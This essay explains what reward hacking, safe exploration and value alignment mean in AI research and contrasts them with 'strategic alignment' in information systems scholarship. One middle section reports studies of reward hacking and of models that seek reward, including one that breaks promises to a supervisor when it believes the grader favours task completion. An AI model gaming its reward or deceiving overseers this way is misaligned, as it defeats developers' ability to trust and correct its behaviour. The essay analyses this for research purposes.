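# How the Meaning of AI Alignment Terms Changed in Business and Information Systems Research

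## What the terms mean in AI research

AI alignment is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in line with what people value. The concern is older than today's systems, but it became a practical problem when developers began training systems with rewards, because such a system can do exactly what it is rewarded for and still not do what its developers wanted. Researchers have named several of the resulting problems, including reward hacking, safe exploration and value alignment.

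Information systems research is the business-school field that studies how organisations build, adopt and use computer systems. Its scholars already had their own meaning for "alignment", and management researchers had long studied targets that backfire. From about 2020, writers in these fields adopted some AI terms, renamed others and combined them with these older ideas. Readers need the original meanings in some detail to judge what changed, including where AI researchers disagree about them.

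### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. It takes an action, the situation changes, and a rule chosen by the designer, called the reward function, gives the result a numerical score, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. After many rounds, the system has a *policy*, which determines what it does, or how likely it is to take each action, in every situation it may meet. Training pushes the system towards the highest total reward, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward function has no direct effect on the outcome.

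Developers of language models use the same method. A model first learns to continue text. Then a *grader* scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a second model trained on human ratings.

Nobody can write a formula for "a clean office" or "a helpful answer", so designers score something they can measure, such as the number of messes a camera detects or the share of tests a program passes. This measurable substitute is called a proxy. Theorists contrast it with the *true reward*, a hypothetical rule that would score exactly what the designer wants. In most real projects the true reward is only an idea, but researchers need it to state what goes wrong.

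### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design or careless training. It sorts the problems by where the process goes wrong. In reward hacking, the fault lies in the objective. The function the designer wrote has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A system with this fault would misbehave even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

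"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no messes, it may disable its vision. If the designer rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it may make new messes to clean. In both cases, the robot has found a valid way to earn reward under the rule as written, without any malfunction.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects. A robot that must move a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way because its designer forgot to mention vases. That robot has still moved the box, whereas a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing messes has not done its job. This difference is easy to miss when the example is a sales target.

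They also list general causes of reward hacking. A robot sees only part of its surroundings, so the designer has to base the reward on what it observes. A complicated system, like a long program, has more bugs to exploit. If a neural network computes the reward, unusual inputs can make it give the wrong result. A measure that correlates with success in ordinary conditions may stop doing so when it is strongly optimized, which economists know as Goodhart's law. A score can reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular. Some physical device has to compute the reward, so a capable enough agent could tamper with the device.

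This list supports Amodei and colleagues' view that reward hacking is more than a series of individual designers' mistakes. If the causes are general, they argue, general methods may work against them, and designers can do more than choose a better objective next time. For example, designers can plant "trip wires", loopholes that a system could exploit but should not, and watch whether it does. They can combine several proxies, which may be harder to game together. They can also cap the reward, which removes the gain from extreme strategies, though a cap does not stop the robot that closes its eyes.

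"Intent" and "spirit" are good enough for recognising cases and no use for proving anything. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take a true reward function and a proxy, and a set of policies open to the system. Write J_true(π) for the total true reward that policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for the total proxy reward. The two functions are *hackable* on that set of policies if it contains two policies, π and π′, such that

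J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

In words, some change of behaviour (here, from π′ to π) raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two functions are *unhackable*. A change that raises the proxy score but leaves the true one unchanged does not make them hackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1,1,1], or one point per clean room. The designer might instead reward only the attic, with the proxy [1,0,0], or only the attic and bedroom, with [1,1,0]. The robot can clean any combination of rooms, including none, so it has eight possible policies.

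| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1,0,0] | Proxy [1,1,0] | True reward [1,1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic, kitchen | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic, bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together (1 against 0), while the true reward ranks them the other way (1 against 2). The proxy [1,1,0], which omits only the kitchen, is not hackable. Each extra point on it means one more of the two rooms it counts, which adds one true point, and the robot can lose at most one true point in exchange, by skipping the kitchen. A higher proxy score can therefore go with an unchanged true total, but never with a lower one. Skalse and colleagues draw the informal rule that a designer may leave details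 out as long as all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

An unhackable proxy can still lead to poor results. The definition guarantees only that improvement on the proxy will not make things worse. Under [1,1,0], for example, the robot can earn the maximum proxy reward forever without entering the kitchen.

The result also depends on conditions that short summaries tend to omit. Rewards are never negative and add up room by room, the robot can choose any set of rooms, and its choice involves no chance. If its battery lasted for only one room, even [1,0,0] would be unhackable, because "bedroom and kitchen" would no longer be an option. If the robot could randomise, [1,1,0] would be hackable too. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, earning 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic and kitchen nine times in ten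 and only the kitchen otherwise, earning 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second robot's behaviour to the first's raises the proxy by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.9.

That small calculation is an instance of the main theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy can be described by how often it leads the system into each situation and to each action there, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. Because policies can be random, the possible frequencies fill a solid region, and from a point inside it the system can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction. If two reward functions rank policies differently and neither scores them all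 the same, some small shift raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result also holds when the system is limited to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of chance, since those sets are solid regions too. Every reward function is sure to have an unhackable partner that ranks policies differently, without scoring them all the same, only if the designer limits the system to a finite list of policies.

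The theorem is strong because the definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict", since it counts any disagreement between the two rankings, even one that training would never reach. In their example, a dishwashing robot might, in principle, score badly on dishes but solve climate change. That behaviour has low proxy reward and high true reward, so it makes the pair hackable even though it is no cause for concern. A pair can also be hackable without hacking ever happening. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues on how often it does happen, which used hand-built proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

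A rival definition tries to fix the strictness with a threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost every usable proxy is hackable under the earlier definition. Their definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a *reference policy*, which is some existing way of behaving. Hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which builds on this definition, also describes it as the less strict of the two. In the house example, setting the correlation condition aside, a robot that cleans only the attic after optimising the proxy is reward hacking if the previous cleaner did two rooms, but merely mediocre if the previous cleaner did none. This definition is closer than the earlier one to a question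 a manager might ask, which is whether the new system is worse than what it replaced.

The definitions differ on thresholds but share a technical core, without which the term no longer describes the failure it was coined for. A process optimises hard for a proxy that stands for a separate standard, and the resulting behaviour does well by the proxy but badly by the standard. The optimisation distinguishes this failure from a poor measure, and the separate standard distinguishes it from a system that somebody merely dislikes. None of this requires a neural network. Alongside a misbehaving game-playing boat, Skalse and colleagues list universities that reject their best applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. The term can therefore legitimately apply to an organisation if the writer still identifies all the parts of the core.

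### Reward-seeking, and where the research stood in late 2026

The systems in the older examples had no notion of what a reward was. The boat in the racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track because circling scored well. Language models, however, can reason in words about who is grading them and what the grader probably checks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a separate term for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

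Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes the two ideas with four cases. The boat hacks its reward without seeking it. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, seeks reward without hacking it. A model that cheats because it works out that cheating would increase its reward does both. A model that just solves the problem does neither. Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and a co-author of the July study, reports that many people, including academics, confuse the two.

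Some models refrain from cheating and look well behaved wherever they expect a grader, so counting hacks will not identify them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed. They made two copies of the model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise when the leadership prefers honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

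The researchers applied this to snapshots from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3 model. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier snapshot were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training the model to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

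The o3 run included no safety training, so these figures describe what reward training does when nothing counteracts it, not how a finished product behaves. It is also unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model does not overturn the finding, but it is evidence against assuming that training by reward automatically produces reward-seeking.

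Other work examines why such habits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates a simple version of the process, using a small artificial policy trained on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also had a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait still spread when it tended to accompany high-quality actions, and it declined when it tended to accompany poor ones. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with success, closely matched these changes. *Physics of RL*, which uses another toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail.

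"Reward hacking" in the sense of 2016 and 2022 describes what a system does and how two scores rank it, but not what the system represents or aims at. A business paper that applies the term to an AI system with a hidden motive is using the newer concept, which requires a different test.

### Safe exploration

A robot with the right objective can still do damage while it learns, because learning by trial and error requires trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Amodei and colleagues describe safe exploration as the problem of keeping those trials from having "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". For example, their cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

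A common way to make this exact is to give the system a second score. Alongside the reward there is a cost, which counts harm, and the designer sets a limit d. Let π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on be the policies that the system goes through as it learns. Safe exploration then asks for the highest reward subject to

J_cost(πₖ) ≤ d for every k,

where J_cost is the expected harm under a policy. The words "for every k" do the work. If the limit applied only to the last policy, a robot that started thirty electrical fires in training and none afterwards would pass. Its final behaviour would be safe and its exploration would not.

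A limit on average harm can also allow a very rare disaster, because rare events may add little to the average. That may be tolerable for scratched furniture, where less damage on one day can offset more on another. It makes little sense for harm that ends the trial or can't be undone, which is presumably why the 2016 definition mentions irrecoverable consequences separately. For such harm, designers need a limit on each trial.

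The 2016 wording and the formula also treat harm differently, which will matter for commercial uses. The wording weighs harm against the value of what the system learns, so a large enough benefit could justify considerable damage. The formula limits the cost to d, however large the reward. Researchers call both versions safe exploration, so a writer who adopts the term has to choose one.

The system must avoid certain actions before it has learned that they are harmful, so the knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Designers can let the system make its mistakes in a simulator, show it examples of competent behaviour, confine it to situations they already know to be safe, or give a person a veto over risky steps. Each of these methods slows the system or limits what it can discover. A robot could satisfy any limit by never trying anything new, but it would then learn nothing.

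The technical core has three parts: a learner that must act in order to learn, harm that comes from the trials themselves, and a limit that holds during learning. Neither general caution nor testing a finished product before its release has all three. The core does not specify who bears the harm or who sets the limit d. This gap is consistent with Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe's complaint that the 2016 framing is too narrowly technical for systems that operate among people.

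### Value alignment

The definition of reward hacking takes the true reward as given, and the definition of safe exploration takes the cost as given. Value alignment concerns where the reward and the cost come from. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the problem into two questions. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative question is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode.

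Knowing how to build values into an AI system does not settle which values to choose, or vice versa. A company with a perfect method for installing values could still install bad ones, and a parliament could agree on excellent principles that no engineer knows how to build in. Gabriel also points out that "what people want" can mean their literal instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, or their real interests, and these can conflict. The two questions are not fully independent, because the methods engineers use may limit which values they can encode.

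The cleaning robot example shows that the technical question of whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the normative question of whose preferences count. In another pair of cases from Skalse and colleagues, the proxy [1,1,1] rewards every room equally. This proxy is unhackable if the true reward is [1,1.5,2] but hackable if it is [1,1.5,3], because the kitchen alone is then worth 3 and the attic and bedroom together only 2.5. If these two true rewards belonged to two people in the same house, one of whom cooks a great deal, the same robot with the same proxy would carry a risk of reward hacking by one person's standard but not by the other's, and further engineering could not settle whose standard counts.

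Skalse and colleagues draw a more general conclusion about designers who hope to reward only a narrow task and leave out wider human values. If the narrow reward is treated as a proxy for those values, the theorem implies that some change in behaviour will increase the reward while serving the values less well. They see this as a reason to look at methods that do not rely on maximising a reward, but they caution against strong conclusions because their definition is so strict. They also recommend that developers who use learned rewards validate the resulting policy before deploying it.

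Much of the research that uses the phrase does not keep to Gabriel's clear split. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched the literature up to November 2023, reviewed 172 papers and analysed 85 in full. They found that researchers share a rough understanding of value alignment, but that their definitions are "diverse and often shallow" and some papers give none. Some papers mean that a person and a machine should have matching objective functions, an idea McKinlay and colleagues trace to work on machines that learn what a human wants by cooperating with that human. Others name a broad goal but not how to reach it, and still others mean a fit between values and social norms.

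One person did the review's coding, so the themes depend on that person's reading. But the screening favoured papers that tried to define value alignment and discussed its difficulties, which should make the field look more careful than it is. The reviewers still found it imprecise. The search also kept only papers with a computer science tag, so business scholars cannot be blamed for the imprecision, which was already in the source field.

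McKinlay and colleagues' own definition treats value alignment as work that continues for as long as people and AI agents deal with each other. Together they have to spell out what abstract values mean in a particular setting and act on them, while allowing for the limits of human and machine thinking and weighing the competing demands of different groups. This definition covers both of Gabriel's questions and has the merit of allowing for changes in values and disagreement between people. It is also very hard to fail, because although researchers can test whether a system broke a stated principle, it is much less clear what evidence would show that an ongoing process of balancing was absent.

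The broader term "AI alignment" has a similar problem, with higher stakes. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that it covers at least three ideals, which differ both in what they aim to align and in the standard they use.

| Ideal | What one aligns | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behaviour of a system | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | A system as people use it in a real setting | Some outside moral or social standard |
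| Takeover avoidance | The goals of a future, highly capable system | Goals that do not lead it to take control from humans |

These ideals can conflict, because a step towards one can be a step away from another. For example, research that makes language models invent fewer falsehoods improves task reliability, and it may help society if models then spread less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that the same research makes systems more capable without making their goals any safer. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument based on selected examples, and they concede that some uses of the word fit none of their headings. The conflict they describe is still real, even if their taxonomy is incomplete.

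The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, among researchers concerned with the goals of very advanced future systems. Academics and companies then adopted it for other purposes. By the time OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, a model could count as "not aligned" because its answers were untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful. The meaning had therefore widened within AI research before most business scholars encountered the term, and a scholar who cites "the AI literature" for its meaning can find support for almost any of these readings.

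Value alignment therefore has less technical content than the other two terms. A paper that uses it can reasonably be expected to specify whose values or preferences are meant, how they were determined, and how they are supposed to change what the system does. A paper that specifies none of these uses the term without the technical concept.

### Four questions for a borrowed term

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori gave the general problem its established name, "conceptual stretching", in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). Scholars stretch a concept when they widen it to cover new cases until it loses its content. Sartori argued that to cover more cases, they should openly drop some of the concept's defining features and accept a more general concept.

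A term can be applied to a new setting without being stretched. For example, an employee who games a bonus scheme can meet every core condition of reward hacking. The concern here is dilution, which means widening a term until it rules out little and no longer points to a particular test or remedy. Four questions, applied to each later case, help distinguish a fair extension from a diluted one.

1. **What does the process optimise?** An answer names a reward function, a sales figure, a customer rating or some other quantity that someone or something is pushing up. "Performance" is too vague to count.

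2. **Whose aims are the standard?** They may be those of the developer, the firm that bought the system, its customers or the public. The household with two tastes in kitchens shows why the same system can pass by one standard and fail by another.

3. **Where does the gap between the two arise?** It may lie in the scoring rule, in the trials that a system makes while it learns, in what training happened to favour along the way, or in a disagreement between people that was there before anyone built anything. The remedy depends on which it is, and a better metric will not resolve a dispute over values.

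4. **What observation would reveal the gap?** For reward hacking it is a proxy that rises while an independent measure of the real goal falls. For unsafe exploration it is a record of harm during the trials, whatever the finished system does. For reward-seeking, where outward behaviour can look faultless, it takes an experiment that changes what the model believes about its grader and checks whether its conduct changes too.

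## Strategic alignment: the older meaning in information systems research

A business paper about "aligning AI" may answer none of these four questions without diluting the AI research meaning of "alignment", because its author may not have borrowed the term from AI research. Information systems scholars have written about "alignment" since the 1980s. They mean the fit between a firm's technology and its business strategy, which they call strategic alignment or, very often, just alignment. A reader who doesn't know this will misread much of what these scholars now publish about AI.

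### From the organisation chart to four domains

Leonard and Seddon (2012), in *A Meta-model of Alignment*, find an early use of "alignment" in surveys of computing managers by the Society for Information Management, a professional body. The surveys appeared in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading journal in the field, between 1982 and 1996. The 1984 survey of managers' most important issues defined one of them as "aligning the IS organization with that of the enterprise". The issue was whether the computing department was in the right place on the organisation chart to supply the information the firm needed.

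By the early 1990s, "alignment" was used to describe goals rather than departments. *Whose Responsibility is IT Management?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, called the concept "central and pivotal" in the literature on information technology in a footnote. CSC Index's *Strategic Alignment* (1992), a report for practitioners, described a state in which a business's goals and its computer systems are in harmony. According to the report, most firms could never fully reach that state because their goals kept changing, but they gained more the closer they came.

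Most later work builds on a model by John Henderson and N. Venkatraman. They published several versions, and the 1993 article is the most widely cited. *Strategic Alignment*, their 1990 working paper, explains the reasoning at length. Firms had first used computers for administration, such as payroll, and then for the rest of their operations. In both roles, technology served a strategy already chosen by others. But by then some firms were using technology to compete, where it could change the strategy itself. Henderson and Venkatraman therefore gave technology its own strategy, separate from the day-to-day running of the computers. The resulting model has four domains, each with three kinds of choice.

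| | Business | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| **External: position in a market** | *Business strategy*: which products and markets, what the firm does better than rivals, which alliances and ventures | *Technology strategy*: which technologies, which strengths (such as reliability), which partners and contracts |
| **Internal: arrangements inside the firm** | *Organisational infrastructure and processes*: structure, workflows, skills | *Technology infrastructure and processes*: architecture, work processes, skills |

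*Strategic fit*, which runs down a column, is the match between a position in the outside market and the internal arrangements that support it, on either the business or the technology side. Eastman Kodak made an external choice about what to buy in the technology market when it handed its data centres to IBM, and an internal one when it decided how to divide systems development among its business units. *Functional integration*, which runs across a row, joins business to technology. American Express supported its business strategy by investing in electronic imaging so that it could send customers copies of their receipts with the monthly statement, which set its travel services apart from those of competitors.

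Henderson and Venkatraman reserve the term "strategic alignment" for something wider than a match between two or even three domains. They worry that a firm can improve each pair of domains separately and end up with contradictory demands. Suppose a publisher decides to sell custom textbooks, which requires flexible systems, while its internal cost controls require standard ones. Each demand is reasonable, but the IT staff can't meet both.

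They also allow influence in both directions, since technology strategy may "both shape and support business strategy". This is one way the analogy with AI alignment fails.

The working paper proposes a model and illustrates it with company examples that don't test it. IBM funded the research and is the partner in two of the four examples that distinguish technology strategy from internal management. IBM's involvement doesn't suggest that the model is wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

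### Measuring a fit

To test whether alignment benefits a business, researchers needed a way to measure it. Yolande Chan, Sid Huff and colleagues surveyed North American manufacturers and financial services firms by mail for *Business Strategic Orientation, Information Systems Strategic Orientation, and Strategic Alignment* (1997). They measured the strategic orientation of each business, the strategic orientation of its information systems, and the fit between the two. They then examined how these measures related to business performance and to people's ratings of how effective the systems were.

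Researchers can compute such a fit in more than one way. A questionnaire might score how strongly a firm pursues innovation and cost control, and how well its systems support each. A researcher can pair the firm's score for innovation with the systems' score for innovation, then do the same for cost control. Or the researcher can treat each set of scores as a single profile and assess how well the two profiles fit together. The 1997 data favoured this holistic approach, which is consistent with Henderson and Venkatraman's warning about pairs.

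Alignment predicted the effectiveness of the systems better than strategic orientation did. Alignment, business orientation and systems effectiveness all had positive effects on business performance. The survey also found that user satisfaction, a common measure of computer systems, did not capture important strategic aspects of their effectiveness. In AI research terms, satisfaction was a poor proxy, but this was not a case of reward hacking, because the survey did not show anything raising satisfaction at the expense of strategy.

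These results are encouraging but hard to interpret as cause and effect. A prosperous firm can afford systems that suit its strategy, and managers of a successful firm may be more likely to judge its systems effective. A mail survey cannot easily distinguish either possibility from a real benefit of alignment.

### A large literature and its critics

*IT Alignment*, an annotated bibliography by Chan and Reich (2007), summarised more than 150 articles. The literature kept growing, and *Information Technology Alignment and Innovation* (Chan, Krishnamurthy and Ghawe, 2021) reviewed three decades of it alongside research on innovation.

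Benbya, Leidner and Preston (2019) took a narrower sample in *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment*, which they updated in September 2023. They searched one journal from its first issue to July 2023 for "alignment" and related words such as "fit", "linkage", "congruence" and "harmony", and found 67 articles. Even within this one tradition, some articles used the words only colloquially, and the researchers had to remove these by hand, which left 34. Of these, 27 studied whole organisations, and most relied on surveys or case studies.

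Scholars who used the concept also criticized it, and much of its later history consists of their replies. One criticism was that technology strategy should not simply have to conform to business strategy. Researchers came to describe the two as adjusting to each other as they developed, an idea Henderson and Venkatraman had partly anticipated with their two-way link. Another criticism was that studies compared firms' plans, which firms often don't follow. Some later work therefore measured the strategies that firms actually carried out.

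A more damaging objection is that a close fit can make a firm rigid, because systems that match today's strategy may be the wrong ones when the market changes. Researchers responded by treating alignment as a continuing process of adjustment rather than a state that a firm reaches. Benbya and colleagues define it this way and conclude that periods of misalignment can be beneficial because they prompt adjustments. *Aligning Alignment with Strategic Context* (2017) raises a related objection, that most of this research looks inward at a single firm, although digital businesses depend on networks of other firms and on an environment that keeps changing.

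Whether alignment improves performance is still not settled. Leonard and Seddon list a study by Palmer and Markus of quick-response systems in specialty retailing that found no benefit from alignment. Benbya and colleagues say there is no universal evidence of a direct or positive effect. They point to a 2014 meta-analysis by Gerow and colleagues, which pooled earlier results and found a positive relationship between alignment and performance overall, but a negative one for strategic alignment in some situations. A firm might, for example, put so much effort into planning that it neglects its work, or align its strategy at the top without involving middle managers. The pooled result favours alignment's defenders, but I would not call alignment a proven route to profit.

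### The two meanings side by side

Strategic alignment and AI alignment both describe a match between technology and what people want. The two ideas are similar enough that some vendors' definitions conflate them.

| | Strategic alignment | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What should match | A firm's technology plans, structures and skills | What an AI system is driven to do |
| What it should match | The firm's business strategy and organisation | What people intend or value |
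| How it usually fails | Plans conflict, or the market changes and the systems don't | The training rewards the wrong thing, or people disagree about what is right |
| Usual evidence | Questionnaires and case studies | Tests of how the system behaves |
| Usual measure of success | The firm's performance | Behaviour that meets the intended standard |

The technology in Henderson and Venkatraman's examples had no objective. An imaging system at American Express could be a bad investment, but it could not learn an unexpected way to score well on a performance measure. Managers did all the optimising, so it made sense to look for misalignment in their plans. When a system is trained by reward, the system itself can also be misaligned.

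A firm can therefore have either kind of alignment without the other. For example, a retailer whose strategy is to win customers through fast service might buy an AI agent to answer complaints, reorganise its support staff around the agent and train them well. All four domains would then fit together. But if the developer trained the agent to maximise the number of complaints marked as resolved, it may learn to close them without helping anyone. Conversely, an agent may do exactly what its users want but contribute nothing to the firm's strategy.

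CSC Index expected firms to gain more the closer they came to full alignment. That is plausible for a firm's plans, but it is a risky assumption when an AI system optimizes a proxy, because a proxy can stop tracking the intended goal once it is optimized (Goodhart's law).

The most important difference may be which side adapts to the other. In the older tradition, a firm can achieve alignment by changing its strategy to suit a new technology. If an AI system changed people's values to suit its behaviour, most AI researchers would call that a failure. Even a definition that allows values to change, such as the one from McKinlay and colleagues, needs some way to distinguish changes people would endorse from changes the system caused merely to make their values fit its behaviour.

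### A test case from 2026

A recent review of AI and business strategy would be a likely place to see the two meanings merging, if they were. *Strategic Alignment of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with Business Strategy and Value Creation* (Ikart, 2026) reviews 79 publications selected from an initial 1,688. It argues that AI creates little value by itself, and that the value comes when a firm fits AI to its processes, governance and culture, and keeps adjusting that fit.

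Ikart never uses "alignment" in the technical sense. The review uses "alignment drift" when discussing the long-term value a firm gets from AI, though an AI safety researcher might take the phrase to mean that a model's goals are changing. It also attributes many reported failures of AI to "breakdowns in alignment and integration", meaning that organisations failed to fit the technology into their work. "Exploration" also has its management sense, the search for new opportunities, which James March contrasted with exploiting existing ones.

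This is not dilution, because Ikart cites Henderson and Venkatraman, continues their line of research and doesn't claim support from work on reward hacking or value alignment. The review also doesn't show that business scholars in general ignore AI alignment. Its listed search terms include "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "generative AI" and "strategic information technology", but not "AI alignment" or "value alignment", so it could easily have missed relevant papers.

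The review has a different weakness, which comes from its own research tradition. In Ikart's model, strategic alignment results from a firm's ability to notice opportunities, seize them and reorganise, but elsewhere the review treats alignment as such an ability itself. A researcher testing the model would need to measure the ability and the outcome separately, or the claim that one produces the other would be true by definition. Treating alignment as a process addressed the old criticism of rigidity but made alignment harder to measure, much as it did for value alignment.

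The review does raise concerns about how AI systems behave, but under other names. Ikart advises managers to watch for bias and unintended consequences and to use AI to support human judgement without replacing it. The advice is sensible, but a manager who follows it still has no explanation of how training can produce the unwanted behaviour, and so has little idea what to look for.

### Whether the old concepts carry over

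Some information systems scholars doubt that their field's usual concepts are specific enough for AI. In *Technological Non-Specificity and the Toaster Test*, Jarrahi and Sawyer propose a rule of thumb for judging whether a study deals with the properties of the technology it discusses. One way to apply it is to replace "AI" with another technology and see whether the argument changes.

Ikart's central claim has hardly changed from one Henderson and Venkatraman made in 1990, that adding powerful technology to an existing organisation was unlikely to bring superior competitive benefits. The claim may be a lasting truth about organisations, but because it has changed so little, it tells a manager little about AI in particular. Other parts of the review depend more on the technology. For example, Ikart argues that continuous data analysis speeds up a firm's decisions and ties them more tightly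 together, which can make the whole arrangement fragile.

Journal editors have raised a similar concern. *Generative AI Is Neither Just Another IT Artefact nor a Colleague*, an editorial by Riemer, Peter and colleagues (2025), gives methodological guidance for studying generative AI. According to the University of Göttingen's summary, submissions on the subject have risen sharply since systems such as ChatGPT became widely available. The summary contrasts that growth with how authors examine the technology itself.

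Other papers extend the field's existing theories. *Integrating the AI Artifact in the IS Artifact* (Albrecht and Viale Pereira, 2026) places AI within the field's established concept of an information system. *Autonomous Multi-IS Systems* (Gerlach and Gnewuch, 2026) applies representation theory to AI agents that work through several other systems. In this theory, an information system is a representation of some part of the world. The paper uses the theory to identify gaps that can hinder an agent's task.

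A 2026 essay in the *Journal of Information Technology*, which also published Chan and Reich's bibliography, takes the opposite position with the deliberately provocative thesis that AI systems are not information systems. If that is right, scholars can't assume that concepts developed for information systems apply to AI, and have to make the case for each one.

The basic idea of strategic alignment would probably survive that argument. A firm can ask whether almost any resource, including its buildings and staff, suits its strategy, so the question doesn't depend on how scholars classify AI. But the assumption that purposes can diverge only through managers' choices does not carry over to AI agents. Managers also have to ask what an agent's training rewarded, which they cannot learn from a survey of the firm's plans.

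## Value alignment: Stuart Russell's principles in information systems papers, 2020 to 2022

Value alignment came into information systems research from AI research, whereas strategic alignment developed within the field. It arrived partly through three principles by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell (2019) offered them in *Human Compatible* as a guide for researchers and developers who want machines to stay beneficial however capable they become. Two years later, Shengnan Han and Shahrokh Nikou restated the principles in *Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment Principles*, which they presented at the Bled eConference, a meeting on electronic business. They credit all three principles to Russell's book, but their third is not on the book's list.

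| | Russell's book | Han and Nikou |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." | "the AI's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values" |
| 2 | "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." | AI is "initially not certain of what human values are", but may learn them by observing our behaviour |
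| 3 | "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." | "we, in this process, must learn to be better persons, or, perhaps, simpler" |

Han and Nikou moved the idea of learning from behaviour into the second principle and replaced the third with a new one about how people should act. Russell's own principles all concern what a machine aims at and what it knows.

### Where "better persons" came from

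The most likely source is a popular TED talk that Russell gave two years before the book came out. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) described a "principle of altruism" and a "law of humility", and defined values as whatever people would prefer "their life to be like". All three phrases appear nearly word for word in Han and Nikou's version. Russell ended the talk by summarising how machines would learn what people want by watching them, and added, "And hopefully in the process, we will learn to be better people." The talk's web address on the TED site also includes the phrase "how AI might make us better people".

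Han and Nikou cite only the book, but they or an intermediate source seem to have drawn on the talk. The stronger evidence is the word "law", because Russell warns in the book that the principles are not laws for AI systems to follow. The words "altruistic" and "humble" are weaker evidence, because the book also describes machines that way.

Russell's third principle in the talk, as later in the book, was that a machine learns what people want "primarily by observation of human choices". The line about becoming better people was a closing remark about a side effect he hoped for. The restatement turned this remark into a numbered principle and changed "hopefully" to "must". It also added "or, perhaps, simpler", which has no counterpart in the talk's closing line or the book's list.

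Russell also changed his own wording. In 2017 he spoke of "values" and had to tell the audience that he did not mean "touchy-feely, goody-goody values". By 2019 he had switched to "preferences". He explains that in ordinary speech values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, while in economics and AI "value" means roughly how desirable something is, whether it is a pizza or paradise. He wanted this technical meaning. Han and Nikou cite the book in which he made this change but keep the older word. They define it in Russell's technical sense, then later use it in a sense closer to the moral one.

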